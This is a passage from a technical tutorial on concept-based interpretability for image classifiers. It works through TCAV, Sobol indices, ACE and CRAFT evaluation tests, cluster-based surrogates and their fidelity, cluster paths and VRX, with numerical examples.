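ACE does this with the TCAV score, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, a preprint that they published the following year. The calculation has four steps:

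1. The analyst records the latent representations of a cluster's sub-images and of some random pictures.
2. They train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the cluster, is the concept vector v.
3. For each picture x of the class, they calculate how fast the class score starts to change as the picture's representation moves along v:

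   S(x) = ∇h(g(x)) · v

Here g(x) is the representation, and h computes the class score from it. The gradient ∇h gives the rate at which the score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose a layer has two activations, the vector for police lettering is (1, 0) and the vector for asphalt is (0, 1). Four pictures of police vans give these results:

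| Picture | Gradient | S for lettering | S for asphalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 0.1) | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (3.0, −0.2) | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | (1.0, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.1) | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Lettering scores 4/4 = 1.0 and asphalt scores 2/4 = 0.5. A pattern with no consistent effect therefore scores about 0.5, while a score of 0 means that moving towards the pattern never raises the class score. The analyst can repeat the calculation with clusters of random sub-images to see how far from 0.5 a meaningless pattern may score.

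Ghorbani and colleagues note that 10 to 20 examples per concept are enough for the method, so ACE's trimmed clusters of up to 40 segments are large enough.

TCAV counts only signs, so it ignores the size of the effect. If the four values for asphalt were all 0.1, asphalt would also score 1.0, even though the average effect of lettering is sixteen times as large. In ACE's ranking for the basketball class, the players' jerseys outrank the ball because moving towards "jersey" raised the basketball score in a larger share of the pictures. The ranking doesn't show whether a jersey adds more to the score than a ball does. The same caution applies to the carousel class, where Ghorbani and colleagues found that the lights were more important than the seats.

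The choice of v can also reverse the result. Fel, Boutin and colleagues describe ACE's concept vectors as the centres of its clusters, whereas the original recipe uses the boundary of a classifier. Suppose a cluster's members lie around (5, 5), the random pictures lie around (5, 1), and the class score is 2a₁ − a₂ for activations a₁ and a₂. The cluster's centre points in the direction (1, 1), along which the class score rises, so the TCAV score is 1.0. The classifier's direction is (0, 1), because the groups differ only in the second activation, and the class score falls along it, so the TCAV score is 0.0.

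The classifier's direction seems the better choice because it leaves out the activity the cluster shares with everything else. But it depends on the random pictures, which is a problem if they are whole photographs and the cluster contains enlarged segments, as in ACE.

Fel and colleagues object to TCAV because it relies on gradients. A gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change in the representation, and gradients in large networks are noisy. They argue that the noise gets worse the farther the chosen layer is from the output.

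However, TCAV has a different problem at the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. There the raw class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every picture. For a given pattern, S(x) is then positive for every picture or for none, so the pattern's TCAV score is either 1 or 0. The gradient has no noise at this layer, but TCAV can't rank the patterns that raise the class score, because they all score 1.

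### The total Sobol index

CRAFT uses a measure from sensitivity analysis, which studies how a calculation's inputs affect its result. It multiplies the amount of each pattern that its factorization finds in a crop by a separate random number between 0 and 1, called a mask. It then rebuilds the representation from the reduced amounts, passes it through the later layers and records the output Y. Repeating this with many sets of masks shows how much Y varies and which patterns cause the variation.

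For pattern i, the total Sobol index is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except i)] / Var(Y).

The numerator is the variance when only the mask for pattern i changes, averaged over many settings of the other masks. The denominator is the variance when all the masks change. A pattern that has no effect on the later layers' output has an index of 0.

The analyst can estimate the numerator by running the later layers on pairs of masks that differ only for pattern i, then taking half the average squared difference between the two outputs. This requires no gradients, and the masks range from removing a pattern to leaving it unchanged.

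For example, suppose the output is Y = 4M₁ + M₂, where M₁ is the mask for lettering and M₂ is the mask for tyres. A random number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the lettering contributes 16/12 to the variance of Y and the tyres contribute 1/12. Their indices are 16/17 ≈ 0.94 and 1/17 ≈ 0.06. The lettering's effect is four times as large as the tyres', but its index is sixteen times as large because variance depends on the square of the effect.

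The index also includes effects that appear only when patterns occur together. If Y = M₁M₂, the lettering and the tyres each affect Y only when the other is present. The total variance is 7/144, and the average variance when one mask is fixed and the other varies is 4/144, so each pattern has an index of 4/7 = 0.57. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the joint effect.

The main weakness of the Sobol index is that it has no sign. If Y = 4M₁ − 4M₂, both patterns have an index of 0.5, although the first raises the class score and the second lowers it. An analyst who reads only the indices might list grass among the patterns that make a picture look like a police van when grass lowers the police van score.

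The masks also change each pattern independently, which can produce combinations that no photograph would. For example, a crop might keep all of its "wheel" and lose nearly all of its "tyre". The later layers never received such representations in training, so their response may reveal little about how they process real pictures. The index also can't measure the effect of anything the factorization misses, because no mask varies it.

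The Sobol index suits factorization much better than k-means. K-means assigns each sub-image to a single cluster, so only that cluster's mask can affect the output. If the output changes, that cluster's index is 1, however small the change.

### Removing and adding patterns

Fel and colleagues compared the two measures with tests called deletion and insertion. For deletion, they ranked the patterns by importance, removed them from the representation one at a time and recorded how the class score fell. For insertion, they started with no patterns and added them back, beginning with the most important. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

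Both tests used a ResNet50V2 network and 100,000 ImageNet pictures, and each was run five times with different random seeds. The Sobol ranking gave steeper curves than TCAV in both tests. It also did better when PCA or either of two other ways of breaking down the representations replaced CRAFT's factorization, so the advantage doesn't depend on how CRAFT finds its patterns.

This is good evidence that Sobol indices predict the effect of removing patterns better than TCAV scores do. But the comparison favours Sobol somewhat, because deletion sets a pattern's amount to zero, which is the extreme case of what the masks do. TCAV estimates the effect of adding a tiny amount of a pattern, which may not match the effect of removing all of it.

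Fel, Boutin and colleagues later showed that other measures do better still at the penultimate layer. The class score there is

y = b + Σ uᵢ(pᵢ · q),

where b is a constant, uᵢ is the amount of pattern i, pᵢ is the pattern itself and q is the list of weights for the class. Each pattern contributes exactly uᵢ(pᵢ · q) to the score. The fastest way to lower the score is therefore to remove the pattern with the largest contribution first, then the next largest, and so on.

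Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that four measures always give this order at this layer: occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and RISE. Occlusion, the simplest, removes one pattern and records how far the score drops. Neither TCAV nor the Sobol index is among the four, and an invented example with b = 0 shows why.

| Pattern | Amount | Effect per unit | Contribution | Sobol index |
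|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.62 |
| Tyres | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Grass | 1 | −3 | −3 | 0.35 |

The class score starts at 2. Removing the patterns in order of contribution changes it to −2, then −3, then 0. The Sobol index ranks grass above tyres because it doesn't account for the sign of the contribution, so grass is removed second, which raises the score from −2 to 1. The gradient alone, which TCAV uses, ranks tyres first because it doesn't account for how little of the tyre pattern is present, so removing tyres first lowers the score only from 2 to 1.

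If every contribution is positive, the Sobol index gives the same order as occlusion at this layer. The theorem doesn't extend to earlier layers, where patterns can interact, so one pattern's contribution may depend on which others are present. Occlusion predictably does well on deletion, since it measures the drop that deletion produces.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues also checked which layer makes importance easiest to estimate. They tested eight importance measures on successive blocks of a ResNet50, using deletion, insertion and a third test that removes random groups of patterns and correlates the drop in the score with the group's total importance. On average, the measures did better towards the end of the network on all three tests. An analyst has to weigh this advantage against the risk that the late layers have already merged some of the parts of a class.

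### Important in how many pictures?

Giving a pattern a single importance score for a whole class can hide differences between pictures. For example, the network may recognize one police van from its lettering and another from its roof lights. Fel, Boutin and colleagues calculate each pattern's importance in each picture separately, then summarize the results across the class with two numbers for each pattern. A pattern's *prevalence* is the share of pictures in which it is the most important one, and its *reliability* is the network's accuracy on those pictures.

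For the lemon class, the texture of the peel was the most important pattern in 90% of the pictures. Another pattern, a pile of round yellow objects, had a reliability of only 40%, and the network was wrong more than half the time when it relied mostly on this pattern.

These two numbers resemble frequency and distinctiveness, but they depend on the network's decisions as well as on what the pictures contain. Roads could appear in 45 of 50 pictures of police vans and still have a prevalence of zero. The ranking can also exaggerate small differences. If the lettering contributes slightly more than the tyres in every picture, lettering has a prevalence of 100% and tyres zero.

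### Testing ACE's clusters in pictures

The tests so far change the numbers inside the network, and the changed numbers may not correspond to any possible picture. Ghorbani and colleagues changed the pictures instead. They took 1,000 new photographs from the 100 classes they had studied, cut them into segments and placed each segment in the cluster with the most similar examples. They then removed the segments one cluster at a time, starting with the most important cluster. In a separate test, they added the segments in the same order.

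Removing the top five clusters caused the network to misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had previously classified correctly. Adding only the top five brought accuracy "within 80%" of its original level, in the paper's words. The experiments also included removing and adding clusters in random order and in reverse order of importance.

One test checks whether removing a set of clusters changes the label, which would mean the prediction depended on something in the removed areas. The other checks whether the set is enough to restore the label without the rest of the picture. A set can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if a network can recognize a van from either its lettering or its roof lights, the lettering is enough to restore the label, but removing it doesn't change the label while the roof lights remain.

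It is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the particular clusters removed, because each pixel belongs to three segments, one at each resolution, and these may be in three different clusters. Removing a van's door, for example, also removes any lettering painted on it, so the network's mistakes might come from losing the lettering even if the door itself doesn't matter.

If the important clusters tend to cover more of the picture than the unimportant ones, removing them will damage the prediction more for that reason alone. Removing clusters in random order doesn't fully rule this out. A stricter control would remove the same number of pixels from unimportant clusters.

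Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the network could still recognize a class when the patterns were out of place. For each class, they made 100 images by pasting examples from its four most important clusters at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebras and ocean liners, the network assigned more than 80% of the images to the right class. For more than half of the classes, it got over 40% right. These results are far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, which the paper wrongly gives as 0.001%.

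The network can therefore recognize many classes from loose parts. It labelled pasted pieces of jersey as basketball, even without a whole player or a court. Together with the TCAV ranking, this is fairly strong evidence that the network associates jerseys with basketball.

But the pasted images don't prove that the jersey determines the label in an ordinary picture of a game, which usually also shows a ball, a hoop and a crowd. A more direct test would be to replace the jerseys in such pictures with plain shirts and check whether the basketball score falls.

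For a large minority of the classes, the network recognized no more than 40% of the pasted images. The arrangement of the parts may matter for these classes, or ACE may have missed an important pattern. The network may also have responded to the blank background or the edges of the pieces. Pasting the same pieces in their usual arrangement would help distinguish between these explanations. If the network then recognized the class, arrangement would be the most likely reason for the earlier failures.

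### Joining crops that fail on their own

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) uses a newer version of the pasting test, which joins crops that the network does not recognize separately. ACE and CRAFT follow the usual order of looking for patterns in the representations and then scoring their importance. This paper's method first scores how relevant the network's activity is to the class, then extracts patterns from the result. It uses crops only to display the patterns.

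This order has two advantages over CRAFT's. Scoring relevance first directs the search towards whatever affects the class, whereas CRAFT looks for patterns that reproduce the representations as closely as possible, so several of them may represent asphalt and sky if these account for much of the activity. The crops are also only for display, so enlarging them can't change which patterns the method finds. But a mistake in the relevance scores also affects the patterns, much as SPACE loses a feature if its heatmap misses it.

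To test the explanations, Herdt and Otero Baguer used them to choose four crops for each ImageNet class. They required that a ResNet50 not predict the class from any single crop. When they joined the four crops into one image, the network predicted the class for 911 of the 1,000 classes.

If one of the crops showed a whole police van, it would be no surprise that the joined image was classified as one. Excluding such crops limits the explanation to partial evidence, and the method finds such evidence for nearly all the classes, not just a few chosen examples.

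Still, the network may only be averaging the effects of the four patterns. A ResNet50 averages its last feature map over all positions before it calculates the class scores. If the crops take up equal areas and don't affect one another, the scores for the joined image are the average of the scores for the crops.

Suppose "police van" scores 5 in all four crops, but "ambulance", "minibus", "fire engine" and "moving van" each score 6 in a different crop and 1 in the other three. The network doesn't predict "police van" for any single crop. In the joined image, "police van" still scores 5, while each of the other classes averages (6 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.25, so the network predicts "police van".

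In a real network, the crops affect one another near the joins, so the average of their scores is only an approximation. An analyst could compare the joined image's actual scores with that average. If "police van" scored much higher than the average, the network would be responding to the combination. If not, each crop was already evidence for the class, and joining them only lowered the scores of competing classes.

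Random crops from pictures of the class, again excluding any that the network recognizes, provide another useful comparison. If these succeeded nearly as often when joined, the result would be only weak evidence for the explanation, since almost any parts of the class would work.

Even a perfect score would show only that the chosen patterns are enough for the network to predict the class in an artificial image. In ordinary pictures of the class, the network may rely on other evidence. To show that the patterns affect the label there, the analyst would have to replace one of them in an ordinary picture with something plausible and find that the label changes.

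### Why one class and not another

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller (2017), who reviews research on this in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the event to explain the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. People choose an explanation by looking for a difference between the two. If someone asks why a network labelled a dog as a malamute rather than a husky, answering that the dog has thick fur doesn't help much, because huskies do too.

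The patterns that matter most for a class are often of little use for such a question. Suppose a picture of a malamute contains three patterns, and the analyst calculates how much each one contributes, at the penultimate layer, to the scores of both breeds. These numbers are invented.

| Pattern | Malamute score | Husky score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fur | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Pointed ears | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
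| Brown eyes | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Thick fur contributes most to the malamute score but adds nothing to the malamute's lead over the husky. That lead is 2.5 points, and 2 of them come from the brown eyes, which contribute least to the malamute score.

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies this idea to automatically extracted patterns. It divides the difference between two raw class scores, rather than a single score, among the patterns. Tests on a range of ImageNet class pairs revealed pair-specific behaviour that the ordinary importance scores did not capture. Such contrasts are most useful when the network has confused two classes or scored one only slightly higher than the other.

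Herdt and Otero Baguer's method can also contrast two classes. This may work unusually well for similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, because much of what they share cancels out.

To contrast two classes, an analyst should extract patterns from pictures of both. If the patterns come only from pictures of malamutes, there may be none for blue eyes, which are common in huskies. The explanation could then omit that the network predicted "malamute" partly because the dog's eyes were not blue.

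## Explaining one image by the clusters its sub-images fall into

Clusters made from 50 pictures of police vans can also help to explain a new picture. The analyst has to keep the centre of each cluster, cut the new picture in the same way as the originals, and use the same layer of the network, so that the new pieces can be compared with the old centres.

### Assigning the pieces

1. The analyst cuts the new picture as before and fits each piece to the network's input.
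2. They record each piece's latent representation.
3. They measure its distance to every centre and pick the nearest.
4. If even the nearest centre lies beyond a set limit, they leave the piece unassigned.
5. For each cluster that appears in the picture, they show some typical examples from the discovery images, mark where its pieces lie in the new picture and count them.

In the six-point example, k-means put the centre of the tyres at (1/3, 4/3) and the centre of the lettering at (19/3, 16/3). With a distance limit of 2, a new piece at (5, 4) joins the lettering, because it is 1.89 from that centre and 5.37 from the other. A piece at (3, 3) is 3.14 from the tyre centre and 4.07 from the lettering centre, so it stays unassigned, though without the limit it would count as a tyre.

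Jain sets each cluster's limit as a sphere around its centre that just reaches its farthest member. A piece counts only if it falls inside, and a piece where two spheres overlap counts for both clusters. In the example, the farthest members lie 0.75 from their centres, so this rule would also reject the piece at (5, 4).

One stray member can make such a sphere far too large, and trimming the cluster can make it too small. If the analyst keeps only the 40 most central of a cluster's 290 segments, the sphere reaches no farther than the fortieth, and the rule would exclude the other 250 even though k-means put them in that cluster. Both problems would be smaller if the analyst used the 95% limit suggested for counting clusters in other classes and set it before trimming.

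The explanation should also include the sub-images that were not assigned to any cluster. If they cover most of the image, it probably contains something that was rare or missing in the discovery images, and the clusters can't explain much of it.

Counts can also be misleading when the pieces differ in size. ACE cuts about 145 segments from a picture, 80 of them at the finest of its three resolutions, so a raw count mostly reflects small segments. Reporting the share of the picture's area that each cluster covers, separately for each resolution, avoids this problem.

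Sovatzidi, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2024), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Interpretable Image Classification*, replace counts with graded similarities. They compare each segment with the most central member of every cluster and calculate

similarity to cluster m = 1 − (distance to cluster m) / (sum of the distances to all clusters).

They then add up the segments' similarities to each cluster. With the two centres above, the segment at (5, 4) has a similarity of 0.74 to the lettering and 0.26 to the tyres, so a borderline segment no longer has to count entirely for one cluster. But every segment adds to the totals, even if it isn't close to any centre. The segment at (3, 3) is close to neither, yet it adds 0.56 to the tyres and 0.44 to the lettering. With 25 clusters, the similarities of any segment average 0.96, so the differences between clusters are small until the totals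 are rescaled.

### From counts to a prediction

To show how the clusters in an image lead to its label, the analyst can fit a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the network's label from the cluster counts. The surrogate is trained on the network's predictions rather than on human labels because it is meant to reproduce the network's mistakes too.

For example, a linear surrogate with invented weights might be

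score = −2 + 1.0 × (pieces of lettering) + 0.25 × (pieces of tyre),

with "police van" as the prediction when the score is above zero. A picture with two pieces of lettering and four of tyre scores −2 + 2 + 1 = 1, so the surrogate predicts "police van". Anyone can check that the lettering contributed twice as much as the tyres. Without the lettering, the score would be −1 and the prediction would change.

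A decision tree instead applies a series of tests, such as whether the picture contains any lettering and, if not, whether it contains roof lights. *Concept Tree* (2019) builds on TREPAN, an early method that queries the network and fits a tree to its predictions. A test in TREPAN can require at least m of n conditions to be true, which could suit clusters well. A van seen from behind may show no roof lights, but it could still pass a test that requires at least two of lettering, roof lights and tyres.

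Fidelity measures how well the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs. For labels, *Concept Tree* defines it as

fidelity = (pictures on which the surrogate and the network give the same label) / (all pictures tested).

Accuracy, unlike fidelity, compares predictions with the correct labels. Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, measured both. They studied a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. At each of four layers, they grouped the activations of whole pictures into 15 clusters and recorded how often each class occurred in each cluster. The surrogate estimates the probability that a new picture belongs to each cluster, then averages the clusters' class frequencies, weighted by those probabilities. If a picture has an 80% chance of belonging to a cluster where 90% of pictures show horses, and a 20%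 chance of belonging to one where 40% do, that layer gives "horse" a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. The surrogate then averages the class probabilities from the four layers.

| Pictures | Network's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 86.9% | 84.5% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 59% | 51% | 61% |

On CIFAR-100, the surrogate was only 8 percentage points less accurate than the network, but their predictions differed on 39% of the pictures. Someone who compared only the accuracies would badly overestimate how well the surrogate imitates the network.

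An analyst has to measure fidelity on new pictures, because Liu and Arık found a fidelity of 100% on the CIFAR-10 training pictures. The analyst should also compare the result with the fidelity of the simplest possible surrogate. If the network labels 90 of 100 test pictures "police van", a surrogate that always outputs "police van" has a fidelity of 90%.

Even a perfect fidelity score covers only the images tested. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this kind of fidelity from complete fidelity, which covers every possible input. Testing images one at a time cannot establish complete fidelity for an image classifier.

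### One cluster per layer

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) run each whole picture, rather than sub-images, through the network and assign its activations at each of several layers to the nearest cluster. The resulting sequence of cluster numbers, such as 2→5→1, is the picture's path. An analyst can then look through pictures with the same path for shared features.

They first tried this on a network they had trained to rely on coloured patches, by adding a red patch to 90% of the cat pictures and a blue patch to 90% of the dog pictures. The network was right 96.5% of the time on similar pictures but only 54% of the time when the patch colours were random, so it clearly relied on the patches. Three paths covered nearly all of 10,000 pictures. One had 4,578 pictures, all but two with a blue patch, and another had 4,572, all but five with a red patch. The third had 847 pictures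 with patches of many colours, split almost evenly between cats and dogs. An analyst who knew nothing about the patches would probably have noticed them from these groups.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler studied a network that sorts celebrity photographs into four hair colours and "bald". To measure fidelity, they trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) to predict the network's label from the path.

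| What the forest received | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Intermediate layers only | 78% |
| Final layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| Full path, 5 final clusters | 81% |
| Full path, 10 final clusters | 88% |
| Full path, 15 final clusters | about 90% |

The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks because the final layer's activations are the class scores, which already determine the label. Adding clusters there mainly restores information that clustering discarded. The 78% from the intermediate layers is more informative about the network's earlier processing, but interpreting it requires a comparison with the share of the most common prediction.

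The forest isn't easy to read either. Vidal and Schiffer showed that any random forest can be turned into a single decision tree that always gives the same answers, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. Even the smallest such tree could be too large for a person to follow.

The number of possible paths grows quickly with the number of layers. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Kroeger and Bindschaedler used 20 clusters at each of three layers and 100 at the last, which allows 20 × 20 × 20 × 100 = 800,000 paths, though only 28,712 occurred. An analyst who looked through the 1,000 most common paths would have covered only 47% of the pictures.

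Paths can also change while the prediction stays the same. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler shifted the celebrity photographs by up to 5% of their width and height, about a fifth of the cluster assignments changed, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 91% on the pictures tested. They interpret this as an early warning that the network's internal representations are drifting. The changes may also be due to the hard boundaries between clusters, since a tiny change can move a picture across one.

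Rare paths helped detect unfamiliar pictures. For this task, Kroeger and Bindschaedler summarized each layer's activations by six statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, and fitted a cluster model that estimates how likely each summary is. If a new picture's summary was less likely than a limit set from the cluster's training members, they replaced the cluster number with −1. Unlike a single distance limit, this rule allows for clusters that are more spread out in some directions than in others. They then flagged any picture whose whole path was rare in training.

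When set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the detector wrongly accepted 6% to 7% of unfamiliar ones on three datasets. The best competing method on each dataset accepted 21% to 65%. The comparison somewhat favours cluster paths, because Kroeger and Bindschaedler chose the number of clusters using pictures from a collection that also served as one of the seven kinds of unfamiliar picture.

### Agreeing for different reasons

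A surrogate can match the network's label on every test picture and still give the wrong explanation. For example, if police lettering and roof lights always appear together in the test pictures, the network might rely on the lights and the surrogate on the lettering, yet their labels would agree.

Fitting the surrogate can't show whether the network relies on the lettering or the roof lights if each picture has as many pieces of lettering as roof lights. A weight of 1 on the lettering and 0 on the lights then gives the same predictions as the reverse, or as 0.5 on each. The analyst needs pictures that separate the two patterns, such as copies with the lettering covered and the lights visible. If covering the lettering changes the surrogate's label but not the network's, the surrogate gives too much weight to the lettering.

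Kumar and Ahuja (2025) raise a different problem in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. The surrogate may perform computation that the reader never sees. ConceptSHAP, for example, finds patterns in a network's activations and then tests them by training a small neural network to reconstruct a full representation from the amount of each pattern. The original network's last layers calculate the class scores from that representation. A high score on this test may be due as much to the extra network as to the patterns, and a person who sees only the patterns couldn't reproduce the prediction.

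They therefore make three demands of a test:

- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, since it stands for the reasoning a reader has to do.
- It should use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores. Otherwise those scores could be completely wrong without affecting the result.
- It should measure errors for all the classes, not just the predicted or correct one.

Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, uses a linear surrogate at the last layer before the class scores. They tested it by making explanations increasingly random, which should worsen the measured faithfulness. SURF passed this test, unlike the earlier surrogates. When they applied SURF to existing methods, they found that many with visually convincing patterns were not faithful.

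The random check is strong evidence against the earlier measures, because a test that can't detect random patterns is not a reliable way to show that patterns are good. But a low SURF score doesn't necessarily mean that the patterns are bad, because SURF tests the patterns and their importance scores together, and some importance scores were never meant to be weights. For example, CRAFT's Sobol indices have no sign, so adding them up as contributions makes no sense.

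### Amounts and heatmaps for each pattern

CRAFT describes a new picture by how much of each pattern it contains. The patterns W stay fixed, and Fel and colleagues find the amounts u by solving

minimize ½‖g(x) − uWᵀ‖² subject to u ≥ 0,

which is a non-negative least squares problem. For example, take the tyre pattern (2, 1, 0) and the road pattern (0, 1, 3), and suppose the new picture has the representation (2, 0.5, 0). Without the restriction on u, the best fit would be about 0.91 of the tyre pattern minus 0.04 of the road pattern. Since amounts can't be negative, the solution is 0.9 of the tyre pattern and no road.

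The fit gives (1.8, 0.9, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0.2, −0.4, 0). This remainder can serve the same purpose as the distance limit in k-means. CRAFT always returns amounts of the known patterns, but if the remainder is large compared with the representation, those patterns don't describe the picture well.

The amounts don't show where each pattern appears in the image, so Fel and colleagues make a separate heatmap for each pattern, marking the pixels that affect its amount. Many heatmap methods use the rate at which the amount changes when a pixel changes. A computer can usually find this rate by going back through the calculation step by step, but here the amount comes from an optimization that may take many steps.

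Implicit differentiation avoids retracing those steps. It uses the conditions that the solution must satisfy, and works out how the amounts have to change for the conditions to keep holding when the representation changes slightly. In the example, the road amount stays at zero for small changes, so the best tyre amount is

u = (2g₁ + g₂)/5,

where g₁ and g₂ are the first two activations. Raising g₁ by a small amount therefore raises u by 0.4 times as much, and raising g₂ raises it by 0.2 times as much. Combining these rates with the effect of each pixel on the activations gives the effect of each pixel on the tyre amount.

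Heatmap methods that don't use gradients also work. The analyst can cover part of the picture, solve again for the amount of each pattern and see which amounts fall. For the astronaut labelled "shovel", Fel and colleagues could mark the dirt and the supposed ski pants separately, whereas an ordinary heatmap would have combined them. These maps show where the patterns are, but measuring their effect on the class score requires an importance test.

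### When the score splits exactly

In some networks, the class score is already a sum of contributions from different positions, so it can be divided up without a surrogate. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) prove this in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* for convolutional networks that average their last feature map and then apply a linear layer, such as ResNet and DenseNet.

Let the feature map have R positions with activations h₁, …, h_R. For class c, the linear layer has a list of weights w and a constant b, called the bias. The class score is

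y = b + w · (1/R) Σᵣ hᵣ = b + (1/R) Σᵣ (w · hᵣ).

The second form follows because multiplying an average by fixed weights gives the same result as averaging the products. Each position thus contributes (w · hᵣ)/R. If the analyst has assigned every position to a cluster, they can add up the contributions within each one:

y = b + Σₖ (nₖ/R)(w · mₖ),

where nₖ is the number of positions in cluster k and mₖ is their average activation in this picture. Each cluster's contribution is its share of the positions times the average effect of those positions.

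Here is an invented example with four positions, w = (2, 1, −1) and b = 0.5.

| Cluster | Activations | w · h |
|---|---|---|
| Lettering | (3, 0, 0) | 6 |
| Lettering | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Tyres | (0, 2, 0) | 2 |
| Road | (0, 0, 2) | −2 |

The lettering contributes (6 + 2)/4 = 2, the tyres 0.5 and the road −0.5. Adding the bias gives 2.5, the same score the network calculates from the average activations (1, 0.5, 0.5).

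The equation holds for any division of the positions, even a random one, so its exactness is not evidence that the clusters are meaningful. It applies to the raw class score, not the probability, which also depends on the scores of all the other classes.

The same equation becomes a linear surrogate, with weights that come from the network itself, when the analyst replaces mₖ, the average for this picture, with the cluster's centre from the discovery images. If the lettering's centre is (2.5, 0, 0), lettering on half of the positions contributes 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Its true contribution is 2, and the two differ because this picture's lettering isn't quite typical.

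None of this works for pieces that the analyst cuts out, rescales and runs through the network separately. A crop of the lettering produces its own feature map, which isn't part of the photograph's feature map, because the surroundings are gone and the lettering is larger. Adding or averaging the crops' scores therefore won't necessarily give the photograph's score.

Boubekki and Clemmensen also tested how well the cluster counts alone predict a picture's label. For each class, they clustered the positions of the last feature map of a ResNet34. To classify a new picture, they assigned each position to the nearest cluster of any class and chose the class whose clusters received the most positions.

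| Pictures | Network | Counts at the last stage | Counts from the last three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| STL-10, ten classes | 86.1% | 85.5% | 77.9% |
| 200 bird species | 79.1% | 75.2% | 52.8% |

Counts at the last stage lose little accuracy. Including earlier stages gives more detailed maps but makes the classes harder to tell apart, especially the birds. The network and the counts could still give different answers on more pictures than the small gaps in accuracy suggest. Unlike the exact sum, the counting rule also doesn't use the network's own weights for the classes.

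To show which clusters mattered, the method calculates each position's effect on the class score and averages it over each segment of the map, so each segment gets a single colour. It also divides the effects by the squared length of the class's weight vector to make different classes comparable. An analyst has to undo this division to get contributions that add up to the actual score.

### Putting the arrangement back

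Counts don't include the positions of the parts. If the analyst cuts out the parts and runs each one through the network separately, a van with two wheels below it gives the same counts as a van with two wheels above it.

Averaging the last feature map over its positions also ignores their arrangement, so shuffling them would leave the class score unchanged. Moving the wheels in the photograph could still change the score, because the activations at each position also depend on its surroundings. A wheel in the sky may activate the last layer differently from a wheel on a road, so a network can respond to arrangement even though its last step ignores it.

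Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, keep the arrangement in a method called Visual Reasoning eXplanation (VRX). They describe a picture by a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point stands for one of a class's most important clusters and holds the latent representation of the matching patch. Each arrow holds the positions of the two patches it joins. If a cluster has no match in the picture, its point gets a small constant value instead. (The paper says that a patch matches when its distance from the centre is *larger* than a limit, presumably a slip.)

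Ge and colleagues make one graph for each class under consideration, so a picture might have a fire-engine graph, an ambulance graph and a school-bus graph. A second neural network, called a graph network, repeatedly updates each point with information from the others. A learned weight on each arrow sets how much information passes along it, and these weights differ between classes. The graph network combines the results into class scores, and training adjusts the network until these scores match those of the original network. During training, the researchers randomly hide one of the detected clusters so that the graph network also learns to match the original network's response to a missing part.

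VRX then estimates how much each point and arrow raises or lowers the score of each class. In one test, Ge and colleagues moved a fire engine's wheels from the bottom of the picture to the sky. The contributions of the arrows between the wheels and the neighbouring parts fell, as they should if VRX takes arrangement into account. This test alone shows only that the graph network is sensitive to arrangement. To show that the original network is too, the analyst has to check how far the original network's fire-engine score falls when the wheels are moved.

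A larger test did use the original network, an ImageNet classifier called Xception. Ge and colleagues took 119 pictures that Xception had misclassified and replaced the parts that VRX identified as the cause. In one case, Xception had labelled a fire engine "ambulance". It labelled the picture correctly after they replaced the wheels with those of another fire engine.

| Change to the pictures | Still misclassified |
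|---|---|
| None | 119 |
| Random patches in place of the bad parts | 117 |
| Good parts replaced by other good parts | 115 |
| Bad parts replaced as VRX suggested | 5 |

The two controls show that not just any edit would fix the label. But unlike the controls, the guided edits also add strong evidence for the right class. A stricter control would paste the same good patch elsewhere in the image and leave the bad part unchanged. If that also corrected the label, VRX might have found a helpful patch without finding the cause of the error.

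In another experiment, Ge and colleagues trained a network on pictures of toy buses, tanks and military vehicles, with each class shown in only one pose, different from the other classes' poses. The network was right 50% of the time when tested on all poses. For most of the mistakes, VRX's explanations showed that the parts supported the right class but their arrangement counted against it. Adding 450 training pictures of the military vehicles in various poses raised accuracy to 60%, while adding 450 in the original pose left it at 50%. This result fits the diagnosis, but anyone who knew how the training pictures had been chosen could have predicted it.

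Ge and colleagues compare VRX's predictions with the original network's in a chart but don't give a single fidelity rate. Kumar and Ahuja's objection also applies here, because the reader sees a few coloured points and arrows, but a neural network turns them into the prediction. VRX restores information that counts lose, but nobody can work through its surrogate by hand.

### Following clusters through training

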